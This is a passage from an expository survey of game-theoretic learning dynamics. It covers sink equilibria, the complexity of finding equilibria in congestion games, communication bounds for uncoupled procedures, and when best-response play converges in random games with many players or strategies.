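Mirrokni and Skopalik's proof turns a computer program into a congestion game. It starts from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a program with limited memory ever answers yes. They modify the program so that it stops for good if it answers yes, and wipes its memory and starts again if it answers no or if a counter shows that it has run long enough to be repeating itself. If the original program answers yes, the modified one eventually stops whatever its memory contains at the start. Otherwise,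 the modified program runs forever when started with its memory wiped.

In the game, each memory cell has a player who chooses the symbol in it. Two more players choose the program's internal state and its position in the memory. Together, the strategies of these memory players describe one moment in the program's run.

Each of their strategies uses two resources of its own. If another player uses the same resource, the first costs both of them 1 and the second costs both a huge amount. A transition player moves the program forward, with help from some auxiliary players who keep the steps in order:

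1. *Read.* The transition player chooses the reading strategy that matches the current memory. Every other reading strategy shares a resource with the huge cost.
2. *Write.* The transition player moves to a strategy that shares a resource of cost 1 with every outdated choice. The memory players affected can each save 1 by switching to the new value.
3. *Check.* The transition player moves to a checking strategy, which has the huge cost until all the memory players have switched.
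4. *Reset.* The auxiliary players return to their starting strategies, and the next round begins.

At every point, essentially the only improving moves are those that carry out the program's current step, so selfish play runs the program. When the program stops, the transition player can bring the game to an equilibrium by switching strategy. If the program never stops, neither does play. The game is therefore weakly acyclic exactly when the program's answer is yes.

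The construction needs strategies that combine many resources, so it does not apply to Milchtaich's single-resource games with player-specific payoffs, which are always weakly acyclic.

### Where play goes when there is a trap

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed sink equilibria as a solution concept for games in which players may never settle. Every finite game has at least one, and random best responses end up in one with probability 1. Goemans and colleagues define the social value of a sink equilibrium as the average total benefit across its profiles, weighted by how often play visits each one in the long run. The price of sinking is the best possible social value divided by that of the worst sink equilibrium.

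The 3×3 game in which (T, L) gives both players 9 has two sink equilibria, (T, L) and the trap. The players' payoffs add up to 18 at (T, L) and to 3 at every profile of the trap, so the price of sinking is 6. The only pure equilibrium, (T, L), is also the best profile, so an analysis of pure equilibria alone would show no loss in total payoff from selfish play.

The price of sinking can also differ sharply from the price of anarchy, which uses the worst Nash equilibrium, including those in which players randomize. Goemans and colleagues construct a game with *n* players in which the price of anarchy is close to 1 and the price of sinking is *n*. Each player has one responsible strategy and many irresponsible ones. For any fixed choices by the others, one of the irresponsible strategies gives the highest payoff, so best responses lead everyone to act irresponsibly. But which one is best depends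 on the others' exact choices. If the others randomize, each irresponsible strategy has a low expected payoff, so most players do better acting responsibly.

When a game has several sink equilibria, Hakim and colleagues compute the probability of ending in each. In their model, players are more likely to make moves that gain them more. At (T, C) in the 3×3 game, the column player can gain 9 by moving to L, and the row player can gain 2 by moving to M or 1 by moving to B, so play goes to the equilibrium with probability 9/12 and into the trap with probability 3/12. The odds are the same from the other three profiles outside the trap and the equilibrium. From a random starting profile, play reaches the equilibrium with probability 4/9. Given the full payoff table, their algorithm computes these probabilities quickly even for large games, but for graphical games, just finding the sink equilibria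 is PSPACE-complete.

Biggar and Shames describe a class of games that is easy to test. A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, has only one sink equilibrium if there are no ties. Suppose there were two, with (a, b) in one and (c, d) in the other. No arrow leaves either of them, so (a, d) cannot belong to one of them, because the arrow linking it to the other would then have to leave one of the two. Both of its arrows must therefore point away from it, to (a, b) and (c, d), and the same holds for (c, b). If *u* is the row player's payoff, the column player prefers a lower *u*, and the four arrows give

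u(a, b) < u(a, d) < u(c, d) < u(c, b) < u(a, b),

which is impossible. A pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium, so if the game has one, there is no trap. A two-player zero-sum game without ties is therefore weakly acyclic exactly when it has a pure equilibrium. This does not hold under best response, because the best-response graph may have additional sinks.

Traps also matter when players change their behaviour gradually. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) study two models of gradual change. In one, players best-respond to the frequencies of the others' past choices. In the other, the replicator dynamic, the probability of a strategy grows if its payoff is above the player's average. They proved that if a trap consists of a single cycle, such as the six-profile cycle in Jordan's three-player ring, the cycle is stable in both models,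 whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Other cycles can also be stable, and the paper gives a fast test for these that uses the payoffs.

### How long improvement takes in congestion games

Every improvement path in a congestion game ends, and if each of the *n* players uses only one of the *R* resources, it ends within *n*²*R* moves. There are at most *nR* different payoffs v(r, k), and replacing each with its rank from 1 to *nR* leaves the improving moves unchanged, because a player who switches compares only two payoffs. Rosenthal's potential is then a whole number no greater than *n*²*R* that rises by at least 1 with every move, which gives the bound. For ten drivers and five roads, the bound is 500 moves.

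The argument fails when players use several resources at once, because they then compare sums of payoffs, and replacing payoffs with ranks can change which sum is larger. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) showed in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that this makes a great difference.

Their result uses the class PLS, short for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, the goal is to find a solution that no small change improves. Given any solution, a fast procedure must compute its value and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is a PLS problem whose solutions are the strategy profiles. Neighbouring profiles differ in one player's strategy, and a profile's value is its Rosenthal potential. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if every other problem in the class can be reduced to it, and nobody has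 found a fast algorithm for any PLS-complete problem.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium in a general congestion game is PLS-complete. Their proof starts from a known PLS-complete problem in which each person chooses 0 or 1 and some groups of three people have weights. The task is to find choices for which no single person's switch would lower the total weight of the groups whose members all choose the same number.

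In the corresponding congestion game, each group has two resources, one for 0 and one for 1. A resource costs nothing with one or two users and costs each user *w* with three. A player who chooses 0 uses the 0-resource of each of their groups, and a player who chooses 1 uses the 1-resource of each. When a player switches, their cost and the total penalty weight change by the same amount, so the equilibria are the solutions of the original problem.

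Two other known hardness results for that problem carry over to congestion games. In some of these games, reaching any equilibrium from certain profiles takes exponentially many improvement moves, whatever order the players move in. Finding an equilibrium that improvement moves can reach from a given profile is also PSPACE-complete. Players who keep improving are still certain to reach an equilibrium, because congestion games are acyclic.

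An equilibrium is easy to compute if all the players travel through a network from the same start to the same destination. For *n* drivers, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar replace each road with *n* copies that can carry one driver each. The first copy takes as long as the road does with one driver, the second as long as it does with two, and so on. A standard algorithm then finds the way to send all *n* drivers through with the smallest total time. For the three drivers who choose between two roads, the copies take 10, 20 and 30 minutes on road A and 25, 27 and 29 on road B. The three fastest take 10, 20 and 25 minutes, which puts two drivers on A and one on B, the equilibrium. This method does not follow the players' moves, so it does not show that they would reach an equilibrium quickly on their own.

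Goals weaker than an exact equilibrium are easier to reach in some games. Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues show in *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete in congestion games where players have weights and delays grow linearly with load, even if the players have very restricted choices. But they also note that a computer can quickly find an approximate equilibrium, where no player can cut their delay by more than a constant factor. Goemans and colleagues proved that in such games, a small number of random best responses brings the total delay within a constant factor of the lowest possible, even though reaching an equilibrium may take exponentially many.

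*Avoiding the Worst* (2026) studies another weakening of pure equilibrium, in which each player only has to avoid their single worst strategy. In games with succinct descriptions, finding such a profile is as hard as finding a pure equilibrium. Both problems are NP-hard in general and PLS-complete in potential games.

### How much players have to tell one another

PLS-completeness concerns what a computer can calculate in limited time when given the whole game. Under an uncoupled rule, however, each player knows only their own payoffs. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, later published in full as *How long to equilibrium* (2010), let players calculate as much as they like and count only the bits they must exchange. Players exchange information through their choices, so with two strategies each, *n* players send at most *n*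 bits per period.

Hart and Mansour proved that any procedure that always finds a pure equilibrium, or establishes that there is none, needs on the order of 2^n bits of communication in the worst case. Their proof uses the known result that two people who each hold a list of items from the same set may have to exchange as many bits as the set has items to find out whether their lists share an item.

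Here the items are the 2^n profiles of a game in which half the players belong to the first person and half to the second. If the current profile is on a person's list, all of that person's players get 2. If not, two of them play matching pennies for payoffs of 0 and 1, so one of the two always wants to move. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. Each person can act for their own players, because those players' payoffs depend only on that person's list. Any quick way to find an equilibrium would therefore let the two people compare their lists just as quickly.

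With 20 players, this takes at least 1,048,576 bits, or 52,429 periods. The task itself therefore makes searches under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules slow in large games, and no other uncoupled rule could avoid exponential time in all games.

Players may need to exchange exponentially many bits even when an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. Hart and Mansour proved a lower bound on the order of 2^(n/2) bits for games with four strategies per player in which every improvement path ends. All such games are weakly acyclic, so weak acyclicity does not guarantee quick convergence under any uncoupled rule. By contrast, players can reach a correlated equilibrium after exchanging a number of bits that grows only polynomially with *n*.

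### Cycles with an exit

In an acyclic game, an improvement path never visits a profile twice, so it has fewer moves than the game has profiles. Improvement paths in weakly acyclic games with cycles have no such limit, and random improvements can take far longer to reach an equilibrium, even when there are only two players and a short path to the equilibrium exists.

Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to *m*. The row player only wants to match the column player. The column player's preferences depend on the row player's number *i*:

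- If *i* is 1, the column player likes 2 best and 1 second best.
- If *i* is between 1 and *m*, the column player likes 1 best, *i* + 1 second best and *i* third best.
- If *i* is *m*, the column player likes *m* best.

All other numbers are equally bad. The only equilibrium is (m, m). The players can climb to it from (1, 1) if the column player always goes up by one and the row player follows. But from (2, 2) until they reach (m, m), the column player gains more by going back to 1 than by going up, and the row player then follows. The game is weakly acyclic because, from any pair of numbers, the row player can match the column player and the two can then climb to (m, m).

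Suppose that each available improvement is equally likely to come next. To climb from (i, i) to (i + 1, i + 1), the column player must first choose *i* + 1 instead of 1, and the row player must then move before the column player goes back to 1. Both happen with probability 1/4, and otherwise play returns to (1, 1). The average number of moves from (1, 1) to the equilibrium is

5 × 4^(m−2) − 3

| Numbers to choose from | Profiles | Shortest path from (1, 1) | Average number of moves |
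|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 317 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 327,677 |
| 20 | 400 | 38 | about 344 billion |

The backward search would confirm almost instantly that the game with 400 profiles is weakly acyclic, but players who improve at random would in practice never reach the equilibrium. If a priority rule stops the column player from moving to 1, play reaches the equilibrium from any profile within 2m − 1 moves, which is 39 moves in the largest game in the table.

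Short paths to an equilibrium always exist in Milchtaich's congestion games and in games with strategic complementarities and single levels, but we can infer little about random play from the bounds on their length.

Other weakly acyclic games have no short path to equilibrium from some profiles. One example combines one of the congestion games that has a profile exponentially far from every equilibrium with two more players, who play matching pennies with the extra strategy X between themselves. The combined game has cycles and is weakly acyclic, but its equilibria are at least as far away as before. A general bound on convergence time therefore has to use more than weak acyclicity. Johnston and colleagues show that most games with many players and a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic, but they do not address how long convergence takes.

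## 2019–2026: Random games and the order in which players move

Games in which random improvement takes billions of moves have to be constructed deliberately. To study typical games, researchers draw the payoffs at random and work out how often play reaches an equilibrium.

### Drawing a game at random

In the standard model, every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The choice of distribution does not matter, because the graphs of moves depend only on how players rank their options. Each of a player's strategies is equally likely to be the best response to any given choices by the others. All best-response graphs of a given size are therefore equally likely, so the probability that play converges is an average over all such graphs.

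This average gives no special weight to games with a helpful structure. For example, *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) cites a proof by Alon and colleagues that the share of two-player games solvable by deleting strictly dominated strategies tends to 0 as the number of strategies grows.

The chance that a given profile is an equilibrium is 1 divided by the number of profiles, so a random game of any size has exactly one pure equilibrium on average. In large games, the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as it does for many rare and nearly independent events:

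P(exactly k equilibria) ≈ 1/(e · k!)

| Pure equilibria | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of large games | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 8.0% |

The number of pure equilibria in a large random game approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 63% of these games have at least one. A game is large here if it has many players, or if at least two players have many strategies. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) traces the 63% to a 1968 paper by Goldberg, Goldman and Newman on two-player games, and the Poisson distribution to work by Powers and others around 1990. The share is higher in small games. Of the 16 possible arrow patterns in a 2×2 game, only the two versions of matching pennies have no pure equilibrium, so 87.5% of these games have one.

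### Many players with two strategies each

Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues studied games in which *N* players have two strategies each. The profiles are the corners of an *N*-dimensional cube, and each edge connects two profiles that differ only in one player's strategy. Two payoffs tie with probability α, so an edge has no arrow with probability α and points in each direction with probability β = (1 − α)/2. The edges are independent because no two of them depend on the same payoff.

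Their proof uses percolation, a subject that began as a model of how fluid seeps through porous material. In percolation, each edge of a network stays open with some probability and closes otherwise, and the question is which points remain connected. The profiles that improvement paths can reach from a given start have the same distribution as the corners connected to that start when each edge of the cube is open with probability β. To see this, explore the game outwards from the start and check each edge between a reached and an unreached profile:

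- With probability β, an arrow leads to the unreached profile, which then counts as reached.
- Otherwise the edge gives no way across. If some other path reaches that profile later, the direction of the first edge no longer matters, because both its ends are already within reach.

Each edge therefore needs only one check, with a chance β of success, exactly as in percolation without directions.

For large *N*, percolation on the cube leaves one connected piece that contains almost all corners. The other pieces are tiny. They are single corners when there are no ties, and they have at most three corners when α is below 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68.

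This rules out a trap, which has at least four profiles. Suppose we reverse every arrow in the game. The reversed game has the same distribution as the original, since both directions are equally likely. No arrow enters the trap in the reversed game, so a path that starts outside the trap can never reach it. The whole trap must then lie outside the giant piece, where every connected piece has fewer than four profiles. If play instead starts inside the trap, it can reach only profiles in the trap, none of which is an equilibrium. This almost never happens in a large game with equilibria, because play can almost always reach at least one.

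Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues conclude that if α is positive and below 0.68, the probability that play reaches an equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows. Without ties, the same holds among games that have an equilibrium. The argument rules out traps everywhere in the game, so almost all of these games are weakly acyclic.

#### What ties change

Ties make a profile more likely to be an equilibrium, because an indifferent player has no reason to move. A profile is an equilibrium with probability ((1 + α)/2)^N, so the average number of equilibria is (1 + α)^N. If every payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then α = 1/2, and a game with 15 players has on average about 438 equilibria among its 32,768 profiles. Equilibria in which every player would lose by switching become extremely rare as N grows, since their average number is (1 − α)^N.

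Play may be unable to reach some of the equilibria. If every player is indifferent at a profile, that profile is an equilibrium, but no improving move leads to it. There are (2α)^N such profiles on average, a number that grows with *N* only if α is above 1/2. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues proved that 1/2 is the exact threshold below which play can reach every equilibrium in almost all large games. Above it, the unreachable equilibria are still a small minority. With 20 players and α = 0.6, about 38 of some 12,000 equilibria are unreachable.

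Ties also speed up convergence. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues left open how long convergence takes, but we can estimate it roughly by treating each new profile as a fresh draw. After a player moves, the new profile is an equilibrium if none of the other *N* − 1 players wants to move, which has probability ((1 + α)/2)^(N−1). With 20 players, this is about 1 in 237 when α = 1/2 and 1 in 524,288 without ties, so play needs hundreds of moves with ties and hundreds of thousands without. Play can therefore take very long to converge even when it does so with probability close to 1.

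### When players take turns in a fixed order

In these results, the next player to move is chosen at random. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares this random order with a fixed cyclic order, in which players 1 to *n* repeatedly best-respond in turn. Both orders lead to an equilibrium in acyclic games, but in other games the outcome can depend on the order.

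In one game, three players in a ring each choose 0 or 1 and want to match the player before them. If play starts at (1, 0, 0) and the players move in the order 2, 1, 3, play cycles through six profiles forever. If they move in the order 1, 2, 3, player 1's first move leads to the equilibrium (0, 0, 0). If the next player is chosen at random, each turn has a 1/3 chance of reaching an equilibrium, so play settles after three turns on average.

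A fixed order that works in one game may fail in another, and in large games it nearly always fails. Let *q* be the number of profiles divided by the largest number of strategies that any player has. This is the number of different situations, or combinations of the others' strategies, that the player with the most strategies can face. With no ties, Heinrich and colleagues proved that

1/(4√(nq)) ≤ P(fixed-order play reaches an equilibrium) ≤ 6n√(ln q / q)

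Both bounds tend to 0 as *q* grows. When each player has two strategies, the upper bound is weak for 20 players, at 60%, but falls to 3.5% for 30 players and 0.17% for 40. With a random order, the probability is close to 63%, the share of games that have an equilibrium.

#### Why a fixed order traps play

Under a fixed order, the current profile and the player whose turn it is determine all later play. If a player faces the same situation on two turns, they respond the same way both times, so the next player also faces a situation they have faced before, and play repeats from then on.

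Repeats come early for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Until the first repeat, every situation is new to the player who faces it, and the best response is equally likely to be any of their strategies. Play therefore looks like a random walk, and some player is likely to face a situation they have faced before after about √q rounds. By then the players have made about *n*√q moves, each with a chance of at most 1/q of reaching an equilibrium, so the chance that they have reached one is at most roughly *n*/√q.

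Heinrich and colleagues bound the probability of reaching an equilibrium by splitting it at a time *t*. The chance of reaching one by time *t* is at most t/q. The chance of reaching one later is at most the chance that no situation has repeated by time *t*, which is about exp(−t²/(2n²q)). Choosing *t* close to n√(2q ln q) makes both terms small and gives the upper bound.

When players move in a random order, returning to an earlier action profile does not by itself trap play in a cycle, because with at least three players, a different player may move next and take play somewhere new.

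#### Simulations of smaller games

To test whether the results hold in small games, Heinrich and colleagues drew 10 batches of 1,000 random games for each combination of numbers of players and strategies. They started play at a random profile, recorded how often it reached an equilibrium, and averaged over the batches. When players moved in a fixed order, play reached an equilibrium less often as the number of players or strategies grew. Games with different numbers of players and strategies but the same *q* reached an equilibrium at nearly the same rate, as the theorem predicts for large games.

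With a random order and three or more players, the success rate quickly settled near 63%, even with few players and more than two strategies each. Heinrich and colleagues could cite a proof only for two strategies per player, and conjectured that the result holds for any number of strategies. Johnston and colleagues have since proved a stronger property, called connectedness, for games with many players.

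Heinrich and colleagues also tested orders between the two extremes in three-player games. They made a list of turns that contained every player at least once, plus some randomly chosen extra turns, then shuffled it and repeated it forever. With a longer list, play was more likely to reach an equilibrium, but took more turns on average when it did. Successful play is faster with short lists partly because it succeeds only when an equilibrium is close, since play that goes on for long usually falls into a cycle.

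Potential games have no such cycles, so a fixed order does not have this drawback. Heinrich and colleagues cite a proof by Durand and Gaujal that in random potential games a fixed cyclic order reaches an equilibrium faster on average than any other order.

### Two players with many strategies

With two players, the order of moves does not affect where best responses lead, because after each best response at most one player can gain by moving. Random turns therefore follow the same path as alternating turns, but take about twice as long because the draw sometimes picks the player with nothing to gain.

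If each player has *m* strategies, Heinrich and colleagues give the exact probability that best responses from a random start reach an equilibrium:

P = (1/m) × the sum, over t from 1 to 2m, of (1 − ⌊1/2⌋/m)(1 − ⌊2/2⌋/m) … (1 − ⌊t/2⌋/m)

Here ⌊x⌋ is *x* rounded down to a whole number. For large *m*, the formula is close to √(π/m). It gives the following values:

| Strategies per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Best responses reach one |
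|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 16.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.5% |

The reason is again that a player can return to an earlier strategy. Suppose a player has used ten strategies, including the current one, and now responds to a strategy that the opponent has never played. The best response is equally likely to be any of the player's *m* strategies. Play is at an equilibrium if the best response is the current strategy, and closes a cycle if it is one of the nine earlier ones. So if the search ends on that turn, it has a one in ten chance of ending at an equilibrium, and that chance falls as play continues.

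The search is also short. If each player has m strategies, the chance that play has neither reached an equilibrium nor completed a cycle after x√(2m) moves is about exp(−x²/2). With 100 strategies each, half of all searches end within about 17 moves.

#### Better responses do better

Players who accept any improvement, not only the largest, usually escape these cycles. In *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, Amiet and colleagues proved that from a given start, better responses in a random order reach an equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e + O(1/m), which is close to the 63% probability that an equilibrium exists. Their proof shows that a large random game with an equilibrium almost never contains a trap.

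If a trap contains *v* cells of a row, these must be the column player's best *v* options in that row, since otherwise an arrow would lead out of the trap. The same holds for columns and the row player. A 2×2 trap must therefore contain the column player's two best options in each of its rows and the row player's two best options in each of its columns, and the arrows between its four cells must form a cycle. Random games with ten strategies per player have on average about one such trap per 16,000 games. With 100 strategies per player, the average is about one per 200 million games.

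Without ties, a *large trap* cannot contain any cell in the equilibrium's row or column. Suppose a trap contains *w* cells of some row. In each of these *w* columns, the row player must prefer the trap's cell to the one in the equilibrium's row, or play could leave the trap. Each preference has probability 1/2, so all of them hold with probability 2^(−w). A trap with only a few cells in each of many rows and columns must contain the best cells of all of them, which is also extremely unlikely.

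The proof shows that better-response dynamics converge but does not bound how long they take. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues see the difference between better and best responses, and the effect of a fixed order of moves, as signs of how much convergence depends on the players' update rule.

### How many cycles a two-player game has

In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (October 2026) counted the cycles that trap best-response play in two-player games where each player has *n* strategies. They draw one point for every strategy and an arrow from each strategy to the opponent's best response to it. Without ties, every point has exactly one arrow out, so every path ends in one cycle and no two cycles share a strategy. Two strategies that are best responses to each other form the shortest possible cycle, which is a pure equilibrium.

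There are [n(n − 1)…(n − ℓ + 1)]²/ℓ ways to form a cycle from ℓ rows and ℓ columns. With independent payoffs, each of them occurs with probability 1/n^(2ℓ), because 2ℓ best responses must all be the right ones. The average number of cycles of this size is therefore

(1/ℓ) × (1 − 1/n)² (1 − 2/n)² … (1 − (ℓ − 1)/n)² ≈ (1/ℓ) exp(−ℓ²/n)

For small ℓ this is about 1/ℓ. The longest cycle usually has length on the order of √n. The average total number of cycles, including equilibria, grows like (ln n)/2, so even large games have few. For *n* = 100, summing the formula over ℓ gives an average of 2.7 cycles, of which one is an equilibrium.

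Play nevertheless has only a 16.9% chance of reaching an equilibrium in such games, because more starting profiles lead to longer cycles. A cycle with ℓ rows and ℓ columns is ℓ times rarer than an equilibrium, but on average ℓ times as many starting profiles lead to it. Play is therefore about equally likely to end in a cycle of any given size up to the order of √n, where an equilibrium counts as a cycle of size 1.

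Karelas and colleagues then compared five relationships between the two players' payoffs:

| Type of game | Column player's payoff | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of cycles, with equilibria, for large *n* | Longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | a separate random draw | 1 | (ln n)/2 | order of √n |
| Symmetric | what the row player would get if they swapped strategies | 2 − 1/n | 3(ln n)/4 | order of √n |
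| Antisymmetric | minus what the row player would get if they swapped strategies | 1 − 1/n | (ln n)/2 | order of √n |
| Zero-sum | minus the row player's payoff | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | (ln n)/2 | order of √n |
| Common interest | the same as the row player's | n²/(2n − 1) | the number of equilibria | no cycles except equilibria |

Random zero-sum games have almost as many cycles as games with independent payoffs, but they rarely have a pure equilibrium. When each player has ten strategies, only about one zero-sum game in 9,000 has one. Common-interest games with 100 strategies per player have about 50 pure equilibria, and every best-response path leads to one of them.

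Best-response cycles also matter for other learning rules. Karelas and colleagues describe simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer of several such rules in two-player games, including reinforcement learning and the replicator dynamic. The share of cycles in a game's best-response structure predicted whether these rules would converge.

### A little common interest goes a long way

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini studied games that lie between the independent and the common-interest type. They start with independent payoffs for both players. Then, at each profile separately, the column player's payoff becomes a copy of the row player's with probability *p*. If *p* = 0, the payoffs are independent. If *p* = 1, the players always want the same thing and the game is a potential game. With *K* strategies each, the average number of pure equilibria is

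p · K²/(2K − 1) + (1 − p)

For any fixed *p* above 0, this number grows in proportion to *K*. When each player has 100 strategies, it is about 1.5 for *p* = 0.01 and about 5.9 for *p* = 0.1.

Let *p* measure the players' common interest and *K* be the number of strategies. Mimun and colleagues proved that for any fixed positive *p*, however small, best responses from a given start reach an equilibrium with probability tending to 1 as *K* grows. This also holds if *p* shrinks as *K* grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/*K*. At *p* = 0, the probability tends to 0.

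A short calculation shows why a small *p* is enough. Suppose the row player has just best-responded. With probability *p*, the column player's payoff at the new profile is a copy of the row player's. Both players then receive the highest of *K* random draws, which has about a 1/2 chance of also beating the column player's *K* − 1 alternatives. Each move therefore has about a *p*/2 chance of reaching an equilibrium, compared with 1/*K* when payoffs are independent.

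With 10,000 strategies per player and *p* = 0.1, each move has a 5% chance of reaching an equilibrium, compared with 0.01% when payoffs are independent. Play therefore needs about 20 moves on average. It rarely cycles that early, because each player has tried fewer than a dozen strategies by then. On this estimate, best-response play reaches an equilibrium about 98% of the time, compared with 1.8% when payoffs are independent.

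The proof is more cautious and relies on a long run of moves in which every profile visited has a copied payoff. During such a run the shared payoff keeps rising, and after *s* moves the chance that the process has not reached an equilibrium is at most 3/(s + 3). Long runs are rare when *p* is small, so this argument gives a strong guarantee only for enormous games. For *p* = 0.1, a 90% guarantee would take more than 10^50 strategies. The estimate above suggests that convergence is likely in far smaller games, and that it may survive even when *p* shrinks almost as fast as 1/√K. Mimun and colleagues left open whether some rate of shrinking gives a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

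For fixed *p*, the number of moves needed does not grow with the size of the game. At *p* = 1 Mimun and colleagues found its exact distribution. In a large game, the payoff after *t* moves is the highest of about (t + 1)K draws at the next comparison with probability t/(t + 1), in which case play stops. The chance that play is still going after *t* moves is therefore 1/(t + 1)!, and the average number of moves is

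1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … = e − 1 ≈ 1.72

In a random game where two players have identical interests and a million strategies each, best-response play settles after fewer than two moves on average. Karelas and colleagues proved that even the length of the longest best-response path in such games grows only like ln n / ln ln n, where n is the number of strategies per player.

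## 2023–2026: Convergence in most games with many players

Two players who best-respond in a large random game usually end up in a cycle. Simulations by Heinrich and colleagues suggested that when three or more players move in a random order, best responses reach an equilibrium in nearly every game that has one. Tom Johnston, Michael Savery, Alex Scott and Bassel Tarbush have since proved most of this. Their 2023 paper covers games with many players and few strategies, and their second paper, from January 2026, covers games with many strategies.

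### Connected games

Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every profile that is not an equilibrium can reach every pure equilibrium by best-response paths. Weak acyclicity under best response requires only that each profile can reach at least one pure equilibrium this way. If a game has exactly one pure equilibrium, the two properties are equivalent.

A game can be acyclic without being connected. The three drivers who choose between roads A and B have three equilibria, each with a different driver alone on B. Suppose driver 1 is on A and the others are on B. Driver 1 is alone on the short road and will not move, so driver 2 or driver 3 moves to A and play stops. Play therefore cannot reach the equilibrium in which driver 1 uses B.

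A game can also be connected without being acyclic. Suppose three players in a ring each choose 0 or 1 and want to match the player before them. Best responses can cycle through six profiles, but both equilibria can be reached from each of the six. From (1, 0, 0), for example, a move by player 1 leads to (0, 0, 0), while moves by player 2 and then player 3 lead to (1, 1, 1).

This matters to a planner who can decide who moves next but not what they choose. In a connected game, the planner can steer play from any profile that is not an equilibrium to whichever equilibrium they prefer. In Milchtaich's three-player congestion game, play starting from (2, 1, 1) reaches the better equilibrium with probability 1/3 if a coin flip picks the mover, but always reaches it if the planner lets player 1 move and then player 3.

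Connectedness also makes it easier to work out which equilibrium players favour in the long run if they occasionally make mistakes. Economists give each mistake a weight, such as the payoff the player gives up, and each best response a weight of zero. As mistakes become rarer, players spend nearly all their time at the equilibria that are hard to leave and easy to return to, as measured by these weights. Finding these equilibria can require adding up weights over long chains of transitions.

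In a connected game without ties, a single mistake is enough to get from any equilibrium to any other, because the mistake leads to a profile that is not an equilibrium, and best responses can lead from there to every equilibrium. Equilibria can therefore be compared by the probability of the most likely mistake at each, and play favours the equilibrium where this probability is lowest.

In the stag hunt, for example, a player who deviates from (A, A) drops from 5 to 3, a loss of 2, and one who deviates from (B, B) drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Because deviating from (B, B) loses more, play favours (B, B), although both players prefer (A, A). If every mistake led to the same loss, neither equilibrium would have an advantage.

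Newton (2024), in *Conventions & social choice in large games*, announced a proof with Ryoji Sawa that almost all large games have this one-shot property. They use this result to match behaviour rules with social choice rules, so that in almost all games, play under a behaviour rule favours exactly the equilibria that the matching social choice rule selects.

### Many players and few strategies

Suppose that each of *n* players has at most *K* strategies, and that *K* is no larger than a small constant times √(n/ln n). Among all games of a given size that have no ties and at least one pure equilibrium, Johnston and colleagues proved that

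share of games that are not connected ≤ e^(−cn)

for some constant c > 0. Every combination of the players' rankings counts as one game and has equal weight. If the number of strategies stays fixed while players are added, the exceptions therefore vanish exponentially fast, and since connected games are weakly acyclic under best response, so do the games that are not weakly acyclic.

Amiet and colleagues' earlier percolation argument required two strategies per player, because the directions of the graph's arrows are independent only in that case. With three strategies, the arrows among the three profiles that differ only in one player's choice all point to that player's best response, so the direction of one arrow can determine that of another.

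Acyclic games are extremely rare by the same count, with a share of at most e^(−cn·2^n) for another constant *c*. When the choices of all but two players are fixed, those two play a small game between themselves. If each has two strategies, this game is matching pennies, which cycles, with probability 1/8. Ten players form five pairs, and each pair faces 256 combinations of the others' choices, which gives 1,280 small games. No two of them share a payoff comparison, so the chance that none of them cycles is (7/8)^1280, or less than 1 in 10^74. Johnston and colleagues prove that with more strategies per player, the chance of a best-response cycle in each small game is still at least 1/8. The bound therefore covers acyclic games, games that are acyclic only under best response, and all congestion games without ties.

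The split between the two kinds of game already appears with three players and two strategies each, where we can count every case. Of the 4,096 possible arrow patterns, 3,134 have a pure equilibrium. All of these are weakly acyclic, 2,492 (80%) are connected, and 1,862 (59%) are acyclic.

For somewhat larger games, Johnston and colleagues drew 10,000 random games with a pure equilibrium for each of several combinations of the number of players and the number of strategies. The share of connected games came close to 1 even with fairly few players and strategies, and the share of acyclic games came close to 0.

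### Why typical profiles can reach one another

The proof treats the best-response graph as random. A line is the set of all profiles that differ only in one player's strategy, so each profile lies on *n* lines, one per player. On each line, all arrows point to the profile that contains that player's best response, and we say that this profile wins the line. In a random game, each profile on a line is equally likely to win it, and the winners of different lines are independent.

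With *k* strategies per player, a profile wins about n/k of its lines on average. Johnston and colleagues call a profile good if it wins at least n/(3K) and at most 3n/4 of its lines. Such a profile has many arrows in and many arrows out. When *n* is large, nearly all profiles are good, and the proof connects them as follows:

1. *Every profile has a good neighbour.* Pick one other profile on each of its *n* lines. No two of these neighbours share a line, so each has a separate chance of being good, and it is extremely unlikely that all of them fail.
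2. *Good profiles that differ in at most three strategies can reach each other.* There are many possible first steps out of one and many possible last steps into the other. Each pair of a first and a last step has some chance of being joined by a path in between, and different pairs use different lines. The chance that every pair fails is at most e^(−n²/(800K²)).
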